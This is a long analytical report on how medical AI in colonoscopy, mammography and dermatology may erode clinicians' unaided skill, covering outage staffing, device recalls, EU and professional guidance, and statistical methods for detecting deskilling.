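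If dermatologists' skills declined, the harm to patients would depend on how good the AI is. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians diagnosed 69% of lesions correctly alone and 80% with an AI system called PanDerm, which scored 81% by itself. On those figures, the clinicians added nothing to the AI. The ASCO Post's *Expert dermatologists outperform AI foundation models in real world skin cancer diagnosis* describes a harder test in 2026, which deliberately included uncommon lesions and photographs of uneven quality. In that test, dermatologists with more than ten years' experience scored 74.2% and the better of two PanDerm versions scored 72.2%, according to ReachMD. PanDerm outperformed doctors with less than three years' experience. New doctors therefore have good reason to defer to it, but if all the doctors in a service did so, the service would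 eventually have no one with the experts' judgement.

### Search, reading and judgement compared

Whether the Polish result applies elsewhere depends partly on how similar the work is.

| | Colonoscopy | Mammograms and other scans | A skin lesion already found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Steer a camera and spot growths as they come into view | Search stored images | Decide what a visible lesion is |
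| Looking again | Requires moving the camera back | Easy | Easy |
| When AI gives its output | During the search | Often during the search | Often after the clinician's own diagnosis |
| Another person's check | Usually none on what the endoscopist missed | A second reader in many European programmes | A pathologist, if the clinician takes a biopsy |

Mammography with automatic marks has the most in common with colonoscopy. In both, clinicians search for something small that is usually absent, software highlights likely places as they search, and an unmarked image can seem safe.

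The rarity of cancer may make radiologists more vulnerable than endoscopists to losing skill. At five cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms will find about 25. An endoscopist with an ADR of 28.4% finds adenomas in about 142 of 500 patients. If software marked 20 of the 25 cancers before the radiologist found them, she would have only five left to practise finding without help. She would still read thousands of normal mammograms, which is also practice, so she might keep more of her skill than this comparison implies.

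Other features of radiology make a decline less likely, or at least less harmful. A radiologist can return to an image and does not have to handle a camera while looking. Many European programmes have two people read each mammogram, whereas American practices use one, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. A second reader protects patients from one radiologist's lapse but does not maintain that radiologist's skill. The protection is weaker if both readers depend on the same software and overlook the same cancers.

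He and colleagues found a slight sign of such overlap in the mistakes of trainees who had used AI in a workshop, although the trainees had become better individually. They combined the trainees' unaided answers into majority votes of three. Workshop AI raised the accuracy of these votes from 70.5% to 73.3%, but this was 6.4 points below what three people with unrelated errors would have achieved. The gap was 5.1 points for trainees who had never used AI.

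Whether the Polish result applies to diagnosing a skin lesion that someone has already found depends on whether the clinicians' attention or skill failed. A lapse in attention would have little bearing on this task, because the search is over. If their skill decayed, dermatologists could lose the ability to recognise a melanoma in the same way. Dermatologists who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer have some protection, because they practise the whole judgement each time and a biopsy then shows whether a suspicion was right. Showing the AI's answer first would remove much of that practice.

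Dermatology has search tasks too, and the Polish result is more relevant to them. A clinician examining a photograph of a patient's whole back has to pick out the few moles that look unlike the rest. In *Automatized self-supervised learning for skin lesion screening*, dermatologists, general practitioners and students did this for 11 patients with and without AI. Of the moles that dermatologists picked, 80–84% were among the AI's top ten for that patient when they worked without it, rising to 92–98% when they worked with it, and some groups of experienced dermatologists then hardly differed from one another. This shows that the AI influenced their choices, but not whether it improved them, because a mole the AI ranks highly is not necessarily a cancer. Melanographers do similar work when they decide which lesions to refer. Their employers could test for deskilling by having them pick lesions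 from a fixed set of photographs without AI, once before they start using it and again a year later.

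## Working when the AI is unavailable: fallback staffing

Clinicians may have to work without AI for an hour or permanently. The software can crash, an update can make it unreliable, the manufacturer can recall it, or the hospital can run out of money for it or lose the supplier. Some clinicians routinely work without AI because their department has equipped only some rooms, as in Yokohama, or because they have moved to a hospital that doesn't have it.

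Few accounts of such failures have been published. None of those below covers both how long clinicians worked without AI and what happened to their patients.

### Documented failures

The clearest count of AI failures comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that software failure stopped the AI from analysing 342 of the 53,052 examinations assigned to it. That is about one in 155, or roughly four days' worth at the trial's pace. Radiologists read those mammograms without AI. This was easy because the same radiologists were already reading the other half of the trial that way, and rolled a die before each session to decide which half to read. A service that uses AI for every woman does not have radiologists regularly reading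 without it.

Some outages take down much more than the AI. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that it interrupted services at at least 759 American hospitals. Researchers counted 1,098 disrupted services and judged that 239 of them directly affected patients. These figures cover digital services in general, so they don't show how many clinicians lost access to AI.

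Faulty updates are harder to notice than crashes because the AI keeps running. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes two cases. At a breast-screening site, a routine upgrade to the mammography system changed how the images looked. The AI's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all examinations until staff recalibrated it. In the second case, a supplier updated a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans. The old and new versions gave different nodule counts for 80% of the scans that both had analysed. In about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up.

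Any one AI device is unlikely to be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices cleared in the United States. Those 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls, including 109 for errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 for a delay or loss of function. A recall doesn't always take a device out of use, because the manufacturer can sometimes correct it on site. But 108 of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

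About 8% of devices had a recall within five years of clearance. If that rate applied independently to each of ten AI products in a hospital, the chance of at least one recall in five years would be 1 − 0.918¹⁰, or 57%.

Hospitals can also lose AI when a supplier gets into financial trouble. Behold.ai, which supplied chest X-ray software to several National Health Service (NHS) organisations, entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, in January 2025 (Digital Health News, *Digital health startup Behold.ai enters administration*, 2025). One hospital had deployed the product 16 months earlier, according to a Royal College of Radiologists register (2023). The news report does not mention any interruption to patients' care.

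The following month, NHS England cancelled central funding for software that outlines tumours and organs before radiotherapy. Some hospital trusts had already started using it, believing the money was secure, according to The Guardian's *‘Ridiculous’ cuts to AI cancer tech funding in England could cost lives*. This software doesn't detect cancer, but funding for detection software could disappear in the same way.

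### Fewer finds per clinician, or too few clinicians

When CADe fails during a colonoscopy, the endoscopist continues without it. The department can examine as many patients as before, but each examination may find less. If the gap between aided and unaided detection is similar to those in Poland and Yokohama, then on a day with 20 colonoscopies, about one patient goes home with an adenoma that an aided examination would have found.

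Mammography services can also lose reading capacity. If a double-reading programme replaces some of its radiologists' readings with AI and reduces its staff to match, it won't have enough radiologists when the AI fails.

Hernström and colleagues tested a system that removed mostly second readings. The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10 for its risk of cancer, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the rate of false alarms was nearly the same.

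In a study of 31,301 women, a Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further and let the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a human reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the share of screened women recalled for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%. Allegretto reports that this met the trial's standard for being no worse than usual care, but according to the abstract it did not.

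Based on the Swedish results, radiologists would find 22% fewer cancers in an outage even if their skills were intact, 5.0 per 1,000 instead of 6.4. Nobody has shown a loss of skill in radiologists like the one among the Polish endoscopists, but if their unaided detection had also fallen by a fifth, they would find about 3.9 per 1,000, or 38% fewer than with AI.

### How many readers a service needs

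If AI removes a share *r* of readings and the service keeps only enough staff for the rest, then returning to full double reading requires

1/(1 − *r*)

times its capacity. The table applies this to an imaginary service that screens 2,000 women a week and would need 4,000 readings without AI. It includes the Danish Capital Region, where AI already works in routine screening and has cut readings by 33.5%, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

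| AI system | Readings staffed for | Capacity needed if AI fails | Weekly shortfall | Readings available per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 66.5% | 1.5 times | 1,340 | 1.33 |
| Sweden | 55.8% | 1.8 times | 1,768 | 1.12 |
| Spain | 36.4% | 2.7 times | 2,544 | 0.73 |

The last column matters most in an emergency. A service staffed on the Swedish model could still give every woman one reading, but it would miss whatever only a second reader would have caught. A service staffed on the Spanish model would leave more than a quarter of its mammograms unread.

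These figures count readings, not hours. German radiologists spent less time on mammograms that AI had tagged as normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, so the readings that AI removes are probably quicker than average. If they took half as long as the others, the Swedish model would need 1.4 times its usual hours in an outage and the Spanish model 1.9 times. But radiologists may read normal mammograms more slowly without the tags, which would push the figures back up.

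A faulty update can cause a staff shortage even while the AI is running. If a fault made the Swedish system send half of all mammograms for double reading instead of a tenth, readings per woman would rise from about 1.1 to 1.5, a 36% increase.

The opposite fault, in which the AI wrongly scores cancers as low risk, is more dangerous, especially on the Spanish model, where no radiologist would see them. If staff took four weeks to notice, the AI would by then have cleared about 5,100 of the imaginary service's 8,000 women, and reading their mammograms twice would take the entire staff seven weeks. On the Swedish model, one radiologist would at least have looked at each mammogram.

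### Five ways to cover the gap

**Restoring double reading** is the standard response, and for a short outage it may be easier than "1.8 times" sounds. Eleven of the 16 Swedish radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, or about 100 a week. At that rate, the imaginary service would employ about 22 readers on the Swedish model and need 18 more. But screening is only part of their job, so the existing readers may be able to cover the extra work. Radiologists in the eye-tracking test by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues took about 29 seconds to read an examination unaided. At that speed, the 1,768 missing readings would take about 14 hours in total, or 40 minutes for each of the 22 readers. Even if real readings take three times as long, each reader would need only two extra hours a week. At that slower speed, each of the roughly 15 readers on the Spanish model would need more than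 four extra hours.

Fallback staffing requires overtime or cancelled work elsewhere in the department. Radiologists can manage this for a week or two, but if the AI supplier has gone bankrupt, they may have to continue until the hospital buys and tests a replacement.

Reserve readers, such as retired radiologists or staff from a neighbouring service, could cover a longer gap. The hospital would have to pay them to stay available and keep their skills current, even though they would do very little work in most years. They are also scarce, because qualified radiologists are in short supply worldwide, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

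Mammograms are stored images, so a service can postpone reading them during an outage, as long as the AI comes back. But a service that stops reading for a week and then works 10% above its normal rate needs ten weeks to catch up. The backlog grows steadily for one week and shrinks steadily for ten, so the delay averages 5.5 weeks for each woman screened during the outage. If the service works 20% above its normal rate, the delay averages three weeks. If radiologists instead double-read as many mammograms as they can during the outage, a service on the Swedish model falls behind by only 44% of a week's work.

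Sending images elsewhere requires a contract and a working network. At Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals, AI helps decide which head scans taken overnight or at weekends can wait for the hospital's own radiologists. This saves about £134,400 a year in fees to outside readers, according to *From Pilot to National Infrastructure*, published by the AI supplier Harrison.ai. If the AI failed, the hospital would presumably start paying those fees again, about £370 a day on average. The outside readers might be busy, though, because a fault in a popular product affects all its customers at once, and they might even use the same product themselves.

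A second AI system would keep the workload down and preserve some of the gain in detection, but the hospital would have to pay for another licence and for connecting and testing the software. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) recommends first running any new AI in "shadow mode", in which it analyses real patients' images but clinicians don't see the results. A standby system could run this way permanently, but it would not help in an outage like CrowdStrike's if both systems ran on the affected computers. The two systems might also disagree about which patients are at risk. Two versions of the same lung tool disagreed in most scans, so products from different companies could differ at least as much.

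Colonoscopy has fewer options, because the search happens while the patient is on the table. If only some rooms have working CADe, the department could reasonably prioritize patients with a positive stool test for those rooms, since Hsu and colleagues found a significant gain from AI only in that group.

### Which patients can wait

For routine screening, waiting for the AI may be better than reading at once without it. Using the Swedish rates, a delay of *D* weeks affects all 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists would find with AI. Reading without AI finds 5.0 on time and misses 1.4, which come to light *T* weeks later. Waiting causes less total delay if

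6.4*D* < 1.4*T*

or if *D* is less than about 22% of *T*. If the missed cancers would otherwise surface after six months, waiting is better for delays of up to 5.7 weeks. If they would surface at the next screening, which in Sweden is 18 months to two years later, the limit is 17 weeks or more.

This is a rough guide because it treats every week of delay as equally harmful, although some cancers grow quickly and some of the extra ones found with AI might never have caused trouble. The gain from AI is also uncertain. At the lower end of its 95% interval, the six-month limit falls from 5.7 weeks to about two, which is still long enough to cover an outage of a few days if the service can clear the backlog quickly.

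The ecancer report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives some support for the view that the extra cancers found with AI are worth finding. In the two years after screening, women in the AI group had 12% fewer breast cancer diagnoses, though chance could explain the difference.

When the AI is unavailable, radiologists should first read the mammograms of women who reported symptoms at screening. They should then read those of women with a history of breast cancer or a hereditary risk, whom the Swedish programme screens every year because they are more likely to have cancer.

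Emergency scans can't wait either, and an AI outage can harm patients by leaving urgent scans too low on the list. In a hypothetical example from the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance, a child with bleeding in the brain has a CT scan at a hospital where AI moves urgent scans to the top of the list. The AI does not cover children, so the scan stays where it is. The radiographer notices the bleeding but assumes that the AI will flag it, and the report arrives hours late. The same could happen to an adult if the AI stopped working and nobody told the radiographers. The hospital in the example responds by moving every child's head scan to the top of the list, and hospitals could apply the same rule to adults during an outage.

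There is little reason to postpone a colonoscopy because the AI is unavailable. A patient who has already done the bowel preparation would have to repeat it, and an endoscopist working unaided will still find most lesions. Delay would be hardest to justify for patients with a positive stool test or alarm symptoms.

Planned downtime is simpler. At Kaiser Permanente, staff get at least 14 days' notice, according to Radiology Today. Schedulers then book no CT or MRI scans for those hours, which leaves the backup systems free for emergencies.

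### What official guidance requires

British guidance covers when to stop using AI in more detail than how to manage without it. In 2024 the Royal College of Radiologists told departments to agree in advance how they would respond to a serious safety concern, and to stop using the product until the supplier has fixed the problem. It also told them to settle the end-of-contract terms when they buy the software, including the cost and time needed to convert any data that depends on it.

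NHS organisations must assess the hazards of AI before they deploy it, and those in England must record these hazards in a log. The College asks them to include the harm AI could do by missing abnormalities or flagging too many. It does not list harm from the AI being unavailable, although a hospital could add this.

In its 2026 guidance, the College asks each department to name someone responsible for monitoring AI, obtain failure rates from suppliers and set its own thresholds for suspending a tool. Since October 2024, British regulations have also required an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. It must include the software version in use, which should help staff trace a fault to an update.

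In the United States, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* comes closest to a rule on fallback skill. It restricts the use of imaging AI to licensed practitioners with the training to interpret the images without it. Radiologists may have earned that qualification decades ago, and the parameter does not require them to show that they can still perform at that level. The document also covers monitoring and retiring AI. It is advisory, and the College cautions against treating it as a legal standard.

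None of these three documents specifies how many readers a service must keep in case its AI fails, how quickly they must be available or how long patients may wait. Plans for general computer failures offer some guidance. AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report on planning for downtime in emergency radiology, describes sending staff prepared instructions, keeping a central log of scans and urgent findings, and meeting afterwards to review problems. These steps assume that the department has enough radiologists and has lost only its computers.

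A breast-screening service that has used AI to reduce its staff also needs to plan who will read mammograms during an outage. It could record in its hazard log the calculated staffing shortfall, the extra hours its radiologists have agreed to work, and the longest acceptable delay for a routine result. If those hours cannot clear the backlog within that delay, the service should keep more of its own readers or arrange outside readers before an outage.

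## Keeping and checking competence without AI

Having enough staff to cover an outage helps little if they can no longer work well without AI. Laws and guidelines on medical AI now address clinicians' competence, but none of those below requires proof of skill without AI.

### What the law requires

The most detailed binding rules are in the European Union's AI Act, under which a hospital that uses AI is a "deployer". According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk AI must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

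Competence with detection software could reasonably include unaided skill, because an endoscopist needs it to notice what the software has missed. But Article 26 does not set a test, a minimum standard or a date for rechecking. Its monitoring duty covers the AI rather than the people using it, so a hospital could comply while its clinicians became worse at detection without AI.

The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires manufacturers to supply high-risk AI in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is worthwhile, but a clinician who is aware of automation bias can still be out of practice.

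Neither article applies to medical AI yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that medical devices did not receive the exemption that machinery received.

The rules apply to a system already on the market by August 2028 only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore keep using software it bought in 2027 without Article 26 ever applying, while a public hospital would probably have to comply by 2030.

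The rules may change again before they take effect. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already protects patients as well as the AI Act does, so that parts of the Act need not apply. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament was due to vote on the revision of device law in December 2026.

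Article 4 already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, it has stated that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. An endoscopist could therefore have excellent AI literacy but a poor unaided ADR.

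### What professional bodies advise

The fullest advice for endoscopists is the 2026 curriculum of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. It consists of six statements, each of which at least 90% of the voters supported. Three bear directly on unaided skill:

- Clinicians who use AI need basic competency in standard endoscopy (93% agreed).
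- Training should teach endoscopists not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions (97%).
- Departments should monitor measures such as ADR before, during and after they introduce AI (92%).

The other three concern understanding AI, practical training with approved systems, and awareness of biases. The curriculum does not specify how a clinician should demonstrate basic competency, or how often. The society states that its position statements "are not rules" and do not set a legal standard of care.

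The statements are expert opinion, because the team found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally. The vote took place in February 2025, before the Polish study appeared, and the team did not allow later changes to the statements' content. Mori and colleagues could therefore cite the Polish result in the explanatory text, but could not add a statement about testing clinicians' skill without AI.

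Guidelines disagree on whether to use CADe. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) makes no recommendation either way, although its *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* accepts that CADe raises ADR. The BMJ's *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* covers colonoscopy for any reason. Its panel recommended against CADe after a joint evidence review with the AGA, The Hospitalist reported. ESGE makes a weak recommendation in favour, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*. These guidelines can help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but they do not cover how to check the competence of endoscopists who use it.

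In radiology, the closest thing to a requirement is the American College of Radiology's practice parameter, but it is advisory and specifies past training rather than proof of current skill. Dermatology appears to have no equivalent.

### How long it takes to notice a fall

A department that reports a single ADR for all its colonoscopies could miss a fall in unaided skill, because AI may keep the overall rate up. It needs to record whether AI was on in each examination and compare the unaided ones with those done before it introduced AI. It would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, by the formula used above for breast screening.

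An endoscopist who does 500 colonoscopies a year and works without AI one day in five does 100 unaided colonoscopies a year. She would need more than eight years to collect 820 after the software arrives. If she compared 100 from before with 100 from after, she would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a real six-point fall in her ADR. To have an 80% chance with the same numbers, her ADR would have to fall to about 13%.

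These numbers are easy to underestimate. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each of their two experience groups, to detect a rise in PDR-5 from 30% to 35%. The formula gives about 1,370 per phase. The two groups combined would reach that number, but either group alone would have only about an even chance of detecting the change.

The table compares ways of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. It assumes that, after AI arrives, each endoscopist does 100 unaided colonoscopies a year.

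| Method | Unaided work needed after AI arrives | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One endoscopist, equal periods before and after | 820 colonoscopies | Over 8 years |
| One endoscopist, against a precisely known earlier ADR | 420 colonoscopies | Over 4 years |
| One endoscopist, running chart | About 230 colonoscopies on average | Over 2 years |
| Ten endoscopists pooled | 820 colonoscopies | About 10 months |
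| One endoscopist, standard test set | About 107 video clips with polyps | A few hours |

Pooling endoscopists' results is the most practical way to use real examinations, but a pooled figure can make detection look better or worse than it is. In Norway, the raw average for the inexperienced group rose partly because its weakest detectors did few colonoscopies in the last phase. A department can avoid this by giving each endoscopist the same weight in both periods. One person's decline is harder to spot in a pooled figure. If one endoscopist's ADR in a group of ten falls by ten percentage points and the others' stay the same, the department's ADR falls by one point, and detecting that would take about 31,500 colonoscopies in each period.

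Pooled data also can't show why detection fell. Data from the Polish centres would have triggered an alarm in early 2022 whether the cause was AI, the patients or the suspended screening programme. A neighbouring department without AI would be a useful comparison, if one still exists.

A running chart detects an individual endoscopist's decline sooner because it updates after every examination. Okumura and colleagues scored their endoscopists against a fixed standard, but a department looking for deskilling should score each endoscopist against their own earlier adenoma detection rate (ADR). To detect a fall in ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%, the cumulative-sum formulas subtract about 0.75 points from a running score for each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma and add about 0.25 for each one that doesn't. The chart signals an alarm when the score reaches 9.3.

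The chart should also never go below zero. Otherwise, it would fall to about nine points below zero after an endoscopist did 300 colonoscopies at her usual rate, which would delay the alarm if she later got worse. With that rule, the alarm comes after an average of about 230 unaided colonoscopies if her ADR has fallen to 22.4%. If her ADR has not changed, a false alarm comes about once every 1,800 unaided colonoscopies. A department with 20 endoscopists whose ADRs have not changed would see about one false alarm a year, which is tolerable if the response is a conversation and a closer look at the figures.

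The chart relies on an accurate starting point. An ADR of 28.4% based on 100 colonoscopies has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, and even with 500 colonoscopies the standard error is 2 points. If her first 100 patients happened to include unusually many with adenomas, the chart would eventually signal a decline that never happened. Departments that have not yet bought AI should therefore record unaided detection for as long as they can before they do. PDR-5 is convenient for this because it needs no pathology report.

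A standard test set is much quicker because every clinician sees the same lesions. Suppose an endoscopist recognises the polyp in 80% of the clips that contain one. The same proportional fall as in the Polish study would take her to 63%, and detecting that fall with 80% power would require about 107 clips with polyps in each sitting. The test would also need clips without polyps, so that she could not score well by reporting a polyp every time. With equal numbers of each and a minute per clip, each sitting would take about three and a half hours.

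However, such a test measures recognition under exam conditions. An endoscopist who has become inattentive in daily work may still pass if she concentrates hard because she knows someone is checking. The test also doesn't require her to steer the camera or look behind folds. The clips must be harder than those in the Würzburg eye-tracking experiment, where viewers found nearly every polyp, and researchers would have to show that a falling score predicts a falling adenoma detection rate. The test is better suited to mammography and skin photographs, where clinicians read the same kind of images in daily work.

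Mori and colleagues suggest another method, a "washout period" in which a department stops using AI and checks how its endoscopists perform. A department that does 100 colonoscopies a week would reach 820 in about eight weeks. Like the Norwegian study, though, a washout could miss a loss that fades within weeks. AI-free days scattered through the year could reveal such a loss.

### Which safeguards have been tested

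No trial appears to have tested whether any of the usual safeguards affects unaided skill over months of AI use. The evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns automation bias.

The most obvious safeguard is to schedule sessions without AI. Regular unaided work is the best-supported way to keep a skill in general, but the colonoscopy studies do not show how much is enough. The Polish and Yokohama endoscopists both did about half of their colonoscopies unaided, and only the Polish group's detection clearly fell. Working unaided half the time did not prevent that fall if AI caused it, and if AI did not, nobody knows whether endoscopists need the sessions at all. At present, the strongest reason to schedule them is that they let a department measure unaided detection.

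Clinicians could also make a first reading before seeing any AI output. They would then practise the whole task every day. This approach suits stored images, which are easy to look at again. The first reading may become less thorough, however, as it did among the non-experts in the 2019 experiment by Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues. A department could reduce this risk by recording the first reading and giving clinicians feedback on it, which would also provide a continuous measure of their unaided performance. In colonoscopy, a full first reading would mean withdrawing the scope twice, which is impractical in most examinations.

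Cognitive forcing makes the clinician commit to a judgement before the AI gives its own. A radiologist might have to mark any suspicious area and rate it before she can see the AI's score. The closest test is a 2020 experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, in which viewers had to click on a suspicious spot to get a prompt. They searched as thoroughly as they did unaided, but they were not clinicians, and the team did not test their unaided skill afterwards. Showing prompts only where the viewer clicks also gives up much of the benefit of AI, because the system cannot point to a cancer that the viewer never noticed.

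Simulation could teach clinicians when to overrule AI and help them keep their unaided skill. Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, a letter responding to the ESGE curriculum, propose simulated cases in which the clinician and the AI disagree, to expose and correct excessive trust or distrust. Mori and colleagues report that no study has tested training in how to interact with AI, in endoscopy or elsewhere. To keep their unaided skill, clinicians would also need simulated cases without AI, on a simulator that required them to expose the bowel wall as well as recognise polyps.

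Refresher training is also untested in clinicians whose detection has fallen after using AI. Because the cause of the fall is uncertain, a department could combine feedback on colonoscope withdrawal times with practice at recognising flat adenomas, and use a test set to check whether recognition had suffered. Sending every endoscopist on an annual course would be wasteful before anyone has shown that it works, but offering one to an endoscopist whose chart has triggered an alert would be reasonable.

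To reduce automation bias, Mori and colleagues suggest designing software with fewer false alarms and easier-to-use interfaces. These changes would probably make CADe less tiring, but endoscopists would have fewer false boxes to check and so get less practice judging for themselves.

Hospitals could test some of these safeguards at modest cost. A radiology department could randomly assign half its readers to make a first reading without AI and let the other half see the AI output immediately. Both groups would take the same kind of unaided test before the department adopted the software and again a year later. Comparing how much each group's scores changed would show whether the first reading had preserved skill. Several departments would need to take part, because one would have too few readers for a firm answer.

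### When trainees should start using AI

Trainees raise a different problem because they have no earlier skill to protect. One view is that they should master colonoscopy before using AI. A trainee who sees a box around almost every polyp may never learn to search for the ones without a box. She also can't judge whether the software has mistaken a fold or a patch of stool for a polyp until she knows what normal lining looks like. A period of unaided work would also give the department a baseline for detecting later deskilling.

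The ESGE requirement for basic competency seems to favour this view. But Mori and colleagues concede that no evidence directly supports it. They make no recommendation on whether AI should come at the start of training or after the basics, and call the question a critical research topic.

Lei and colleagues would rather teach trainees to work with AI than withhold it. They compare AI to the scope guide, a device that shows the colonoscope's position in the body. They write that trainees learn to combine the guide's picture with what they see and feel, and can adapt when it is absent. Citing the small Polish trainee study, they say early use of AI may reinforce careful inspection, but they warn that premature use could cause dependency and overload.

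The comparison is only partly convincing. A scope guide helps with steering, and a trainee who loses it soon notices if the scope forms a loop or stops moving forward, but a trainee who overlooks an adenoma without CADe gets no such signal. The better argument for early use is that most of today's trainees will spend their careers with AI. If they first use it after qualifying, they will have no supervisor beside them while they learn when to distrust it.

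The two views are compatible if training alternates between examinations with and without CADe. A trainee could first learn to handle the scope and recognise common polyps unaided, then use CADe in only some examinations, with a supervisor checking what she missed in both kinds. Feedback matters in the unaided examinations because a trainee who practises without correction can keep missing the same kinds of polyp.

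Proving statistically that a trainee is competent without AI would take many procedures. Suppose a programme requires 95% confidence that a trainee's unaided ADR exceeds the usual minimum of 25%. A trainee whose true ADR is 30% would need about 480 unaided colonoscopies for an 80% chance of passing. That is nearly all of the 500 supervised procedures that the Polish trainees had to complete, and would leave little time for learning with AI. A programme could instead combine fewer unaided colonoscopies with a test set and direct observation by a supervisor, who can see whether the trainee looks behind folds.

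Better evidence may come from Würzburg, where Alexander Hann's team is studying whether AI helps or harms doctors in training, according to heise online. The most useful trials would randomly assign trainees to begin with or without AI and then test them all without it at the end.

### Whether patients should go without AI so that clinicians can practise

An AI-free session may help future patients, but it could disadvantage the patients examined in it. Besides the eight-point gain in ADR, the pooled trials summarised by the American College of Gastroenterology (ACG, 2025) show a small gain in detecting advanced growths, which endoscopists found in 12.7% of patients with CADe and 11.5% without. If everyday practice matched those trials, endoscopists would miss adenomas in one or two more patients in a session of 20 colonoscopies without AI than in one with it. In about one AI-free session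 in four, they would also miss an advanced growth that CADe would have helped them find.

Even so, endoscopists who work without CADe are not denying patients established care. The American and BMJ panels do not recommend it, and the AGA has advised that clinicians "should not feel obligated" to use it. Working without it also spares patients some harms, such as the removal of harmless polyps and extra follow-up colonoscopies. The objection to AI-free sessions would be much stronger if trials showed that CADe prevents cancers or deaths.

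The sessions are harder to justify by their benefits alone. Suppose a department with CADe in every room does 5% of its colonoscopies unaided for practice and another 1% unaided because of breakdowns. If AI adds eight points to ADR, the practice sessions lower the department's overall ADR by 0.40 points. If they completely prevent a six-point drop in unaided ADR, they raise the overall rate by only 0.06 points through the examinations done during breakdowns. To make up the difference, they would also have to raise detection in the other 94% of examinations by about 0.36 points, for example because endoscopists who stay in practice catch more of what the software misses. Such a small improvement is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

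Frequent AI-free days are therefore a poor choice for a fully equipped department that wants only to guard against breakdowns. They are also a poor way to monitor individuals. An endoscopist who does 500 colonoscopies a year, 5% of them unaided, would do only 25 without AI, and it would take about nine years to detect a six-point fall in her detection rate. Pooling results from a few AI-free sessions across the department and giving each endoscopist a yearly test set would provide more information with less risk to patients. If only some rooms have CADe, endoscopists can take turns in the unequipped rooms, so no additional patients have to go without it.

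Radiologists can largely practise without AI while still giving patients its benefit. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so withholding it altogether for practice would be difficult to defend. But a radiologist can read a mammogram unaided, record her opinion and then look at the AI's result before anyone tells the woman the outcome. This takes more of the radiologist's time. Dermatologists can use the same method with photographs.

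An endoscopy unit could try something similar by hiding the AI's boxes from the endoscopist and showing them to a trained colleague on a second screen. If the endoscopist missed a marked polyp, the colleague would say so before the scope moved on. The patient would keep most of the benefit of AI while the endoscopist practised searching without it. But the endoscopist might search less carefully because she knew someone would correct her, and the colleague's time costs money. The arrangement would need testing before a department relied on it.

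When patients have to be examined without AI, the department should tell them beforehand and let them choose an aided examination instead. Patients already accept something similar when a supervised trainee examines them, partly because future patients need trained doctors. Patients with a positive stool test should have priority for the software, as in an outage. The department could assign the others to aided or unaided examinations by date, as in Poland, which would also make the results a more reliable check on unaided skill.
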